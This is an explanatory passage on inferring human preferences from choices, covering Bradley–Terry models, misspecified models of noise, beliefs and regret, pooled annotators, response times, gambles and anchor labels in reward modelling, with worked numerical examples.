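The order is still right and the small gaps are almost right, but the gap of 10 shrinks to less than half its size because log odds change quickly near certainty. Going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.04 to the log odds, while going from 98 to 99 per cent adds 0.70.

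### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study the same question for people who demonstrate a task instead of choosing between pairs. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions, and the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

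They first show that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any data, there could be a person who departs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards.

Their example, with some numbers filled in, concerns a person who picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ is near 1 if she likes large numbers and near 0 if she likes small ones. The observer sees her pick 0.9 and infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with θ below 0.001 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they land in it less than once in a thousand picks, so the model still describes them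 well. Yet an observer who sees a pick of 0.9 should conclude that θ is below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely, because the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to fall. They also prove a positive result. It requires the logarithm of each choice's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. Then, on average over data sets,

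squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between person and model

Because the bound applies to the squared error, reducing the divergence to a quarter halves the guaranteed error.

For a Bradley–Terry pair, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. The curvature is 0.25 for an even split and about 0.01 when one option wins 99 per cent of the time, so the bound is 25 times looser for the lopsided pair. The taster who presses the wrong key violates the condition altogether, because her chance of picking the worse option levels off at 1 per cent as the gap widens instead of continuing to fall.

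The experiments are consistent with the positive result. In one, ten people steered a simulated spacecraft, and the researchers trained a program to imitate them and tried to infer the position of the landing pad. The pilots tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred position became steadily more accurate as the assumed model moved from near-perfect piloting towards the way these people flew.

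This was an easy problem with a single unknown number. The theory also assumes that the correct model would identify the true reward, so it does not address cases where different planner–reward pairs explain the same choices.

### Which errors do no harm at all

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which wrong models of the chooser still lead to exactly the right conclusion when data are unlimited. An observer may want to know only which behaviour is best for the person, or she may want to rank all possible ways of behaving, including random ones. On a single menu, knowing the full ranking amounts to knowing utility differences up to scale.

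If an observer assumes error-free choice, any departure from that assumption can lead to wrong conclusions about both the best behaviour and the full ranking. An observer who assumes the Boltzmann model will still identify the best behaviour as long as the person sometimes takes every action and, in each situation, takes the best action more often than any other. But the observer will get the full ranking right only if the person is a Boltzmann chooser, though β can differ from the assumed value.

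Suppose recipes A, B and C have utilities 2, 1 and 0, and a taster who sees all three picks A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. The Boltzmann fit correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B.

A wrong model can mislead more with pairwise choices than this suggests. In Xing's example, where attention differed between pairs, the better option won a majority in every pair, but the Bradley–Terry fit still ranked the wrong option first. Skalse and Abate consider only behaviour that the assumed model can reproduce exactly. The Boltzmann model can reproduce any nonzero choice shares on one menu, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the shares from three pairs that fail the cycle test.

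They also prove that, for nearly all natural models, the observer can't be sure of identifying the best behaviour if she assumes the wrong discount factor, which sets how much less a person values a reward for each step of delay. The result requires exact agreement, so it doesn't show how much harm a small error does, but a simple case shows how the harm can grow.

Suppose a person is indifferent between a treat worth 1 today and a better one in ten days. If her discount factor is 0.95 a day, the later treat is worth 1.67 to her, but an observer who assumes 0.9 infers 2.87. If the wait is fifty days, the true value is 13 and the inferred value is 194. Hong and colleagues give a bound on this kind of error that is proportional to the difference between the two discount factors. But its multiplier grows without limit as either factor approaches 1, so the bound is too loose to be much use when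 people plan far ahead.

### The wrong noise level

If an observer has plenty of choices of one kind and no prior view about the size of utilities, she can get β wrong without harm, because this only rescales the fitted utilities. A wrong β matters more when she has few choices and considers only utilities of a certain size. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, find that in that case overestimating β is worse than underestimating it.

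In one study, simulated people with different noise levels gave demonstrations, compared paths or stopped a robot in a grid-based navigation task. One observer always assumed a β of 1, another estimated β beforehand from feedback on rewards it already knew, and a third knew the true β. When the simulated people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the first observer did far worse than the other two. When they were less noisy, assuming a β of 1 made its results only slightly worse.

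This is partly because someone who never errs always picks the option with the highest reward, so her true reward function is among the best explanations of her choices whatever β the observer assumes. But if she errs, the probability the observer assigns to her mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises.

For example, suppose the observer considers two possibilities, that A and C have utilities of 2 and 0 or that the taster is indifferent between them. The first is true. The taster picks A over C in nine of ten choices, about what a β of 1 would produce.

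| Assumed β | Which explanation the choices favour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | True utilities, 2 to 1 |
| 1 | True utilities, 39 to 1 |
| 5 | Indifference, 22 to 1 |

With β at 5, the true utilities imply that the taster would pick C only once in 22,000 choices. The nine picks of A can't outweigh the one pick of C, because each is only about twice as probable under the true utilities as under indifference. The observer therefore concludes that a taster who picks A nine times out of ten is indifferent between A and C. With β at 0.1, the observer's beliefs move toward the true utilities, but slowly.

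Ghosal and colleagues also ran a small study with seven people, who gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Estimating β worked better than assuming β = 1 with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult by having the controls slip. It worked no worse with comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The study supports measuring the noise level, but it didn't compare overestimates with underestimates, so the evidence for the asymmetry comes from the simulations and the mathematics.

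Underestimating β can also reduce how much the observer learns. In a simulation where the observer could choose what kind of feedback to request, comparisons were far more reliable than the default β implied, so the observer asked for the wrong kind.

### The wrong account of what people judge

An observer can also be wrong about which quantity people are comparing. To teach a robot or a game-playing program, developers often show people two short clips of behaviour and ask which is better. They usually assume that people add up the rewards within each clip and apply the Bradley–Terry rule to the totals. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge each clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have certain outcomes,

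regret = value of the starting position − (rewards in the clip + value of the final position)

where a position's value is the total reward one can still get from it by acting as well as possible.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is 10 steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away from it. Both have a summed reward of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The first clip ends 8 steps from the goal, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. The second ends 12 steps away, so its regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. With β at 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

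If people judge by regret but the observer fits summed reward, she can fit their preference only by giving steps towards the goal a higher reward than steps away from it, although the true reward is the same for both. This may do no harm while the goal stays where it is, but if someone moves it, the fitted reward still favours steps towards the old location.

Knox and colleagues prove that if people judge by regret, unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of clips would reveal which behaviour is best. The clips with the least regret are exactly those in which every action is optimal, so together these clips contain all the optimal actions. The result holds even if people err, as long as they prefer the clip with lower regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties.

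Summed reward lacks this guarantee, for three reasons:

- If people never err, their choices reveal only an order. Suppose a gamble pays either 11 or −10 with equal chances, and the alternative pays 0. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. People who compare clips of the outcomes rank winning above 0 and 0 above losing in both cases.
- Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, but it can change the best behaviour when tasks vary in length. If each step pays 1 instead of costing 1, the best plan is never to reach the goal.
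- If each clip shows only one step, comparisons contain no information about the discount factor.

The second problem shows that an arbitrary zero point doesn't affect a single choice between recipes, but can change which option has the highest total when someone adds up the scores over a varying number of steps.

To see how people choose, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game in which a van loses money on each step, earns $50 at its destination and loses $50 if it hits a sheep. After removing workers who seemed not to understand the game, they had 1,812 preferences between pairs of clips from 50 people. The regret model predicted these preferences better, with an average loss of 0.57, against 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more.

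When the researchers learned rewards from fewer than about 100 of these preferences, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always did. In this game, then, the wrong model mostly just needed more data. But the comparison favors summed reward, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced worse driving than random moves.

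The regret model also makes a demanding assumption, that people can recognise good play. If people understood a game poorly, an observer using this model would take choices they made out of confusion as evidence of their goals.

### False beliefs

A person can also choose badly because she is wrong about the facts. Suppose a driver who wants to go to the beach takes the left road at a fork, but that road leads to a quarry. An observer who assumes she knows the roads will conclude that she prefers the quarry.

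If q is the probability that she gives to the left road leading to the beach, and she believes that the other road leads to the other place, then

log odds of taking the left road = β × (2q − 1) × (u(beach) − u(quarry))

Her choices at the fork therefore reveal only the product of her belief and her utility gap. With β at 1, each of the following drivers takes the left road 69 per cent of the time.

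| Her belief that left leads to the beach | What she wants |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | The beach, by 1 |
| 0.55 | The beach, by 8 |
| 0 | The quarry, by 0.8 |

Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong model of where actions lead removes the guarantee of identifying the best behaviour, just as a wrong discount factor does. Hong and colleagues also give a bound for this case, proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,000 times that error, so it guarantees little unless the observer has the person's beliefs almost exactly right.

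Errors in their simulations grew more slowly than in this worst case. In one simulated task, each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction, and the simulated people underestimated that risk. They headed for a distant goal past pools of lava when a safer reward was close by. An observer who assumed that they understood the danger would overestimate how much they wanted the goal.

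Adjusting β doesn't reliably correct for a wrong model of the chooser. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and estimating β worked no better than using the default value. For some strengths of this bias, no reward function combined with Boltzmann noise came close to reproducing the behaviour. Estimating β did help with simulated people who cared too little about the future, though knowing their exact bias would have helped more.

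The observer can instead try to infer the person's beliefs too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in machine learning, that infer what people want from sequences of choices. Both model a person as maximising expected reward given her beliefs about the results of her actions. Economists in this field usually explain apparent randomness by assuming that the person sees things that the observer doesn't. For example, a driver who seems to waver between two routes may be responding to traffic reports that the observer hasn't heard.

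Inferring beliefs and wants together requires situations in which one changes while the other stays the same. If the driver chooses the beach with log odds of 1 when there are signposts, and takes the left road with log odds of 0.8 when there are none, she must give a probability of 0.9 to the left road leading to the beach. This assumes that she trusts the signs and that she wants the beach equally on both occasions.

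### Several people recorded as one

Developers of language models usually pool choices from many people and fit one set of scores. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, and 40 per cent prefer B by 10. If everyone chooses the answer they prefer, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry fit scores A higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. But if the units mean the same for everyone, B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

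Noise can reverse this result. If each person follows Bradley–Terry with β at 1, the majority who slightly prefer A pick it only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A then wins only 44 per cent of the comparisons, and the fit favours B. With β at 5, the majority almost always picks A, so A wins most comparisons. Pooled choices therefore reflect how strongly people feel only to the extent that weaker preferences produce more mistakes.

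Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) give an example of the harm this can do in *Distributional Preference Learning*. A company trains a chatbot to advise school students on university admissions. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students. The chatbot learns to leave this information out, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need it.

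When all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled choices provably ranks options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. Equivalently, an option's Borda count is the share of options that each person places below it, counting ties as half, averaged over everyone. This calculation uses only the order in which each person ranks the options, so someone who prefers B to A by 10 units of utility has no more influence on the result than if she preferred it by 0.1.

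The Borda ranking agrees with the ranking by average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, and a technical condition holds. The difference between two such deviations is symmetric around zero, so more than half of people prefer the option with the higher average. In the example with A and B, the deviations are lopsided.

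Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from error-free pooled comparisons, however many there are. If 60 per cent preferred A by 10 and 40 per cent preferred B by 1, the labels would be the same as before, but average utility would favour A.

People may also gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose everyone likes a third answer, C, least, and A wins an average of 80 per cent of its comparisons with the other two answers, while B wins 70. If B's supporters pretend to like A least, A's average falls to 60 per cent and B comes first.

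Pooled data can mix comparisons made under different instructions as well as by different people. In one public data set, some annotators had to pick the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher in 52 per cent of cases, the one trained on harmlessness alone in 4 per cent, and the one trained on both in 25 per cent.

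Their alternative gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. Judging answers by the bottom of that range reduced the figure from 25 to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on helpfulness by only two points. The pooled choices evidently contained some information about the conflict between the two instructions, even though the labels didn't record which instruction each annotator had followed.

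### When no single utility fits the pooled choices

Pooled choices may not fit any utility function. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. The log odds around this loop add up to 3 × log 2, or 2.08, but under a Bradley–Terry model they must add up to zero. Every person has a clear favourite, yet the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

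*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) analyses reward models that score answers using only a list of features. It divides such a model's avoidable prediction loss into two parts. The first arises because answers with the same features must get the same score, even when people can tell them apart. The second arises because no single set of scores fits the preferences that remain when answers are described only by their features. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second, because they expose more cycles in those preferences. In experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

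Cycles alone can't explain that last finding. Adding features can't worsen the best possible fit, because the scores need not depend on the added features. Limited data or restrictions on the scores must also have contributed.

A cycle also needn't make much practical difference. The votes on chatbots that Xing analysed failed the cycle test, but the misfit was small.

Knowing which groups of people produced the pooled figures would help, but pairwise comparisons don't reveal this either. If half of people rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, even though everyone now puts A in the middle instead of B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues, that identifying the types of annotator requires rankings of three or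 more answers.

### Whether there is a utility to find

Calling any of these an error assumes that the chooser has a true utility. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, and that some values may be incommensurable, in which case no single number could rank options that involve them. They also argue that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. They would rather have AI systems follow standards that suit the systems' social roles and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

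Incommensurable values could show up in pairwise choices. Suppose someone choosing between a job near her family and a more interesting job elsewhere picks each half the time. A small pay rise for the first job doesn't change this split, yet she picks the better-paid version over the original 99 per cent of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, she would also pick the better-paid version over the interesting job 99 per cent of the time. Her choices fail the cycle test, but this alone doesn't prove that her values are incommensurable. The two versions of the first job are nearly identical, so an ordinary utility function with correlated disturbances could produce the same pattern.

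One can reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that a utility function may be a useful approximation even if nobody has one. Rawat and Rust describe a project that inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used them to improve a measure of the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. This didn't require any driver to have a fixed utility function. A single set of scores also fitted the results of Bradley's taste tests about as closely as random variation allowed.

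This reply is convincing when the new choices resemble the old ones and someone can check the predictions. It doesn't answer the objection that a person's values include more than what she would choose, because predicting her choices accurately gives no evidence about that. It is also weaker when the fitted utility is used to search for the best possible option, as it was by Tien and colleagues' robots.

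## What further evidence or assumptions recover

More pairwise choices of the same kind can't separate a person's utility from her noise, her attention or her mistakes. Better-chosen pairs help when features are correlated, and best-of-three choices help when some options are near copies of each other, but both record only which option the person chose. An observer can also time the choices, offer gambles, ask about one option at a time or compare several judges. Alternatively, the observer can keep the same choices and assume more about how the person makes them.

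### How long a choice takes

People usually choose faster when one option is much better than the other. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) shows that response times can therefore reveal a preference even when the observer knows almost nothing about the noise in the choices.

Suppose the utility difference between A and B varies from one occasion to the next, and the person picks whichever option is ahead at the time. The hidden utility difference is the average over occasions. If A is ahead by 1 on 60 per cent of occasions and B is ahead by 1 on the rest, A is better by 0.2 on average. If B is instead ahead by 5 on the rest, B is better by 1.4 on average, but the person still picks A 60 per cent of the time. An observer who allows for such lopsided noise can't tell from the choices which option is better.

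Response times can help if a larger difference, in either direction, always leads to a faster choice. The observer sets a deadline and counts how often, out of all occasions, the person has picked A by then and how often B. She doesn't need to know how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

| Deadline | A picked by then | B picked by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 20% | 10% |
| 2 seconds | 45% | 25% |
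| None | 60% | 40% |

If A is ahead at every deadline, as here, A has the higher average utility. A pick of A within one second means that A was ahead by more than some amount z. So for every z, A is ahead by more than z at least as often as B is. The average difference adds up the gaps between these two probabilities:

average of u(A) − u(B) = ∫ [P(A ahead by more than z) − P(B ahead by more than z)] dz

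with z running from zero upwards. None of the gaps is negative and some are positive, so the average is positive.

This test can confirm a majority choice but can't overturn it, because the less popular option is always behind when there is no deadline. If A wins 60 per cent of the time but B is ahead among choices made within one second, the test is inconclusive, because the fastest picks of B could reflect an enormous utility difference or a moderate one.

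If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that nobody compared. Suppose A and B each beat C more than half the time. A's lead over C is above its average on half of all occasions, and those are the occasions when the person picks A fastest. The time by which the person has picked A on 50 per cent of all occasions therefore corresponds to A's average lead. If this time is 1.2 seconds for A and the equivalent time for B is 1.5 seconds, A has a larger average lead over C than B does, so A is better than B. This holds even if one pair is much noisier than the other, which could mislead a Bradley–Terry fit. But a given lead must produce the same response time in both pairs, and it won't if B's recipe takes longer to read.

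Xing measured how much information response times add to choices in an experiment with known right answers. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer. It carried only 0.0001 bits about how much closer, while the response time carried 0.035 bits about this. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

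The figure is only 0.0001 because large and small gaps favoured each bar equally often, so one choice gives almost no information about the size of the gap. Repeated choices give more, since a bar that wins 88 per cent of the time probably has a larger advantage than one that wins 73 per cent. In the attention model, though, repeated choices reveal only the product of the gap and the attention it gets.

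Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near tie from a large difference that the chooser fails to see. The experiment doesn't test this, because larger differences between the bars were also easier to see. A taster who can't tell which of two dishes will be better tomorrow may hesitate as long as she would over two equally good ones.

The experimenters also recorded where people looked. For a given gap, each extra second spent looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, compared with 1.14 for each step of real difference in angle. If looking at an option makes people more likely to choose it, an observer could treat this as a bias and subtract it. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning towards it, and the correction would then remove part of their preference.

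### Response times from annotators

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train reward models. Some annotators are faster than others, so the method compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices. It orders the choices in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score differences.

Suppose an annotator picks A over C in one second and A over B in two. If the model's score differences for these pairs are d₁ and d₂, it gives this order a probability of

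e^(d₁) / (e^(d₁) + e^(d₂) + 1) × e^(d₂) / (e^(d₂) + 1)

With differences of 2 and 1, the formula gives 0.49. Swapping the two differences lowers this to 0.22, so training favours assigning the larger difference to the faster choice. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a difference of zero, which comes last in every group. This pushes the model to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. If a group contains only one choice, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

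The method assumes only that, within a group, faster choices reflect stronger preferences. In simulations where this was roughly true, it matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on all the data while using 61 to 83 per cent of that data. It did notably worse when the researchers shuffled the response times.

Real response times didn't help when Kaufmann and colleagues tried them on MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. They suggest that the times were uninformative because the workers also had to rate and justify each choice. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

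Ranking comparisons by how far four annotators agreed did help, raising accuracy on the same test by 3.0 points and matching the final Bradley–Terry result with about 30 per cent fewer pairs. But agreement summarises repeated choices and is not a new kind of evidence. Four people who all slightly prefer an answer may agree as completely as four who strongly prefer it.

### Gambles with stated odds

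Gambles measure how much better one option is than another by the risks a person will take to get it. Set the utility of A to 1 and that of C to 0, which only fixes the scale and the zero point. Then offer the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. If she maximises expected utility, she is indifferent when

u(B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C) = p

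She is indifferent at a probability of 0.5 with the original utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and at 0.01 with utilities of 100, 1 and 0.

Estimating utility from gambles doesn't require the Bradley–Terry formula or any other specific model of her errors. If she picks the better option more than half the time, she will usually take the gamble when p is above u(B) and usually refuse it when p is below. The observer can therefore estimate u(B) by adjusting p until her choices split evenly. With ordinary pairs, the same assumption about errors recovered only the order of the options. Gambles also recover the sizes of the gaps between them, provided that she weighs outcomes by their stated probabilities. Suppose B's utility is 0.05 and she treats a 1 per cent chance as if it were 5 per cent. She is then indifferent at p = 0.01, so the observer estimates B's utility as 0.01, a fifth of its true value.

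Chambers and colleagues prove that an observer can recover a utility function from finite experiments using gambles over money. In their earlier example, an observer knew someone's preferences exactly but reported utility functions that converged to indifference. Fixing the utility of the smallest amount of money at 0 and the largest at 1 prevents this, because those two utilities can no longer converge. The observer can fix them in advance because she already knows that more money is better. With recipes, she would have to learn from the choices which are worst and best.

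Their setting also includes bets on events without stated odds, which makes it possible to separate what a person wants from what she believes. Gambles with stated odds first fix the utility of money. Suppose she is then indifferent between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and a ticket with a 30 per cent chance of paying $100, where both pay nothing otherwise. She must give rain a probability of 0.3. This kind of evidence was missing for the driver at the fork. The theorem also covers some people who are especially cautious about unknown odds, as long as they maximise expected utility when the odds are stated.

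The theorem assumes the person makes no errors. Chambers and colleagues' result for noisy choices concerns the Wald representation, which ranks options but doesn't measure the strength of preferences.

Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, allow for errors in choices between gambles. They cite evidence that people facing the same risky choice again are consistent only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Their model is Bradley–Terry with expected utilities:

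log odds of gamble W over gamble Y = (expected utility of W − expected utility of Y) / σ

where σ is the amount of noise, or 1/β. Choices determine only utility divided by σ, so they again set the worst payoff to 0 and the best to 1. The noise then has a meaning relative to the distance between these two. If someone takes A over C 88 per cent of the time, the log odds are 2 and σ is 0.5. If she also splits evenly between B and a coin toss for A or C, then B's utility is 0.5. Had her utilities been in the proportions 100, 1 and 0, she would have taken the coin toss 73 per cent of the time.

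The comparisons have to vary enough to determine both utility and σ. Suppose the observer only offers B against the coin toss, and the person picks B 73 per cent of the time. B could have a utility of 0.6 with σ at 0.1, or 0.7 with σ at 0.2, because both give log odds of 1. With N different payoffs, the observer needs at least N − 1 linearly independent comparisons. Even then, the choices determine utility only at the payoffs that appear in the gambles, and the observer has to fill in the utilities of other payoffs.

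Chen and Liu also assume that more money is never worse, that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, and that utility doesn't rise too steeply. In simulations, these assumptions made estimation more efficient, but a wrong assumption can go unnoticed. The second assumption rules out a taste for risk, so no permitted utility function explains the choices of someone who always takes a gamble over its average payoff for certain. The fitted model then has infinite noise and describes her choices as random.

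Chen and Liu prove that the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of choices, but the guarantee is weak for consistent choosers. The bound is proportional to 2 + 2e^(2c), where c is the largest value of 1/σ that the observer allows. This factor is about 111 when c is 2 and about 44,000 when c is 5, though the real error may be far smaller.

### Judging one answer at a time

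If two answers each win half their comparisons, readers may find both acceptable, or they may disagree sharply about one of them. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) try to tell these cases apart in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*. They model each answer's utility as a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s.

To the pairwise choices they add two yes-or-no labels for single answers, which they call anchors. One might record whether an answer is acceptable and the other whether it is excellent. Suppose that people say yes when the answer's utility exceeds τ₁ for "acceptable" and τ₂ for "excellent". The observer converts each share of yes answers into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which the average exceeds the threshold. Then

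s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

The table shows two answers with the thresholds at 0 and 2.

| Answer | Say it is acceptable | Say it is excellent | Average utility | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 84% | 16% | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 69% | 31% | 1 | 2 |

X and Y each win half of their direct comparisons, whatever their standard deviations. A single anchor wouldn't separate average from spread either, because 84 per cent would also call an answer acceptable if its average and standard deviation were both 2. The thresholds also give scores a common zero point, which makes answers to different questions comparable.

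Fang and colleagues argue that pairwise choices can't identify the averages and standard deviations, but their proof uses only shifts of the zero point and changes of scale, which are harmless. If the noise is independent, Thurstone's count of equations and unknowns suggests that enough comparisons might determine the standard deviations up to scale. Anchors are most clearly needed when averages are equal, as with X and Y, or when there are only a few answers.

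They also require everyone to use the same thresholds. If people's strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1, the observer will estimate X's standard deviation as 1.41 instead of 1.

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four public data sets in which annotators often disagreed. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on MultiPref, the versions with anchors judged 78 to 82 per cent of cases correctly on RewardBench, an earlier version of the test that Kaufmann and colleagues used. The same model without anchors reached 73 per cent. Bradley–Terry reached 72 per cent when trained on the annotators' vote shares and 76 per cent on majority votes. On a second benchmark, however, Bradley–Terry scored 59.3 per cent, higher than two of the three versions with anchors, which scored 56.3 and 58.2 per cent.

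It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from separating averages from spreads. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from large language models acting as judges, not from people. The Bradley–Terry models did not get these labels, so the anchored models may have done better simply because they had information from a stronger model. Each answer's labels also came from a single scorer, so they did not show how much people disagreed about that answer.

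The estimated spreads were useful in one test, in which Fang and colleagues used the trained models to select the best of several answers. Marking down answers with uncertain scores led to better selections, as measured by another reward model.

### Several judges who share a utility

An observer with choices from several people may want to know whose to trust. Suppose two tasters both have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for recipes A, B and C, but one has a β of 1 and the other a β of 0.5.

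| Taster | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The table gives their log odds, which are twice as large for the more consistent taster on every pair. If the observer knows that both tasters have the same utilities, she can infer that one β is twice the other. But utilities of 4, 2 and 0, with β at 0.5 and 0.25, would produce the same log odds. For any pair, every judge's log odds contain the same utility difference, so dividing one judge's log odds by another's cancels it and leaves only the ratio of their βs. A third judge adds another ratio but still doesn't fix the scale.

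The observer also can't tell from the ratios which options are better and which are worse. If the signs of both tasters' β and of all the utilities were reversed, the table would stay the same. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that at least one taster usually picks the better option.

The ratio is still useful for combining the tasters' judgements. When choices split nearly evenly, the information in each one is proportional to β², so one choice from the more consistent taster gives about as much information as four from the other. The observer can also check whether the two tasters' log odds are proportional. If the noisier taster's log odds were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the two couldn't both be Bradley–Terry choosers with the same utilities. But proportional log odds don't prove that they share a utility, because the noisier taster may care half as much about the differences between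 recipes.

To find the level of β, the observer needs a utility gap whose size she already knows. Xing could estimate β in the bar experiment because the experimenters had set the angles. Across the 25 people, one step of difference in angle added between 0.45 and 2.70 to the log odds of a correct choice. An observer of recipe choices has no comparable measure of the gap between two recipes.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

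Many ordinary decisions are already gambles. A doctor, for example, often has to decide whether to treat a patient who may not be ill. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study what such decisions reveal, a problem known as inverse decision theory. Here the hidden preference is how bad the doctor thinks it is to miss an illness, compared with giving a needless treatment. If she minimises her expected loss, she treats when the probability of illness is at least

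c = cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of missed illness)

If a missed illness is four times as bad, c is 0.2. An observer who sees her treat a patient with a 21 per cent risk but not one with a 19 per cent risk can infer that she considers a missed illness between 3.8 and 4.3 times as bad.

If a perfect test told the doctor who was ill, she would treat exactly those patients whatever the value of c, so an observer could not infer c from her decisions. Laidlaw and Russell therefore find that uncertainty makes the preference easier to identify. If the doctor decides optimally, the observer needs cases with risks arbitrarily close to c, both above and below it. The number of decisions required is inversely proportional to the permitted error and to how common these borderline cases are.

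They also allow for a doctor who considers only certain rules, such as those based on a few symptoms, as long as she uses the best of them. If the observer knows which symptoms she uses, he can work out the risk given those symptoms alone and look for the threshold as before. If he doesn't, he also needs to assume, roughly, that a small change in c doesn't abruptly change how closely rules based on other symptoms could imitate her decisions.

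This gives the observer a way to allow for some systematic mistakes without listing them in advance. But he still has to know what the doctor believes the risks are. If she thinks every risk is half its true size and her c is 0.2, she will start treating at a true risk of 40 per cent. An observer who uses the true risks will conclude that she considers a missed illness only 1.5 times as bad as a needless treatment.

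### Modelling how people think

The observer can also use a more realistic model of how people choose. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a cognitive science model in which a person is computationally rational, meaning that she makes the best choice she can with limited and noisy mental calculations. She forms a rough impression of each option's overall value and a separate impression of which option scores higher on each feature. She then picks the option with the highest expected utility given these impressions.

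Rough impressions of value can explain why adding an option sometimes makes an existing one more popular. Suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. A third flat costs slightly more than the cheap one and is slightly further away, so she can easily see that the cheap one is better on both counts. Because she has only a rough impression of each flat's overall value, this comparison is some evidence that the cheap flat is a good one, and she becomes more likely to take it. Luce's formula can't produce this effect.

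The original model is too slow to use for inferring utilities, so De Peuter and colleagues built a faster approximation. They fitted it to human choices and extended it to cover patterns that the original can't explain. On large human datasets, it led to significantly better inferences than existing variants of Bradley–Terry, both when the questions were fixed in advance and when the program chose each one as it went. It also recovered utilities better in simulations of several practical tasks.

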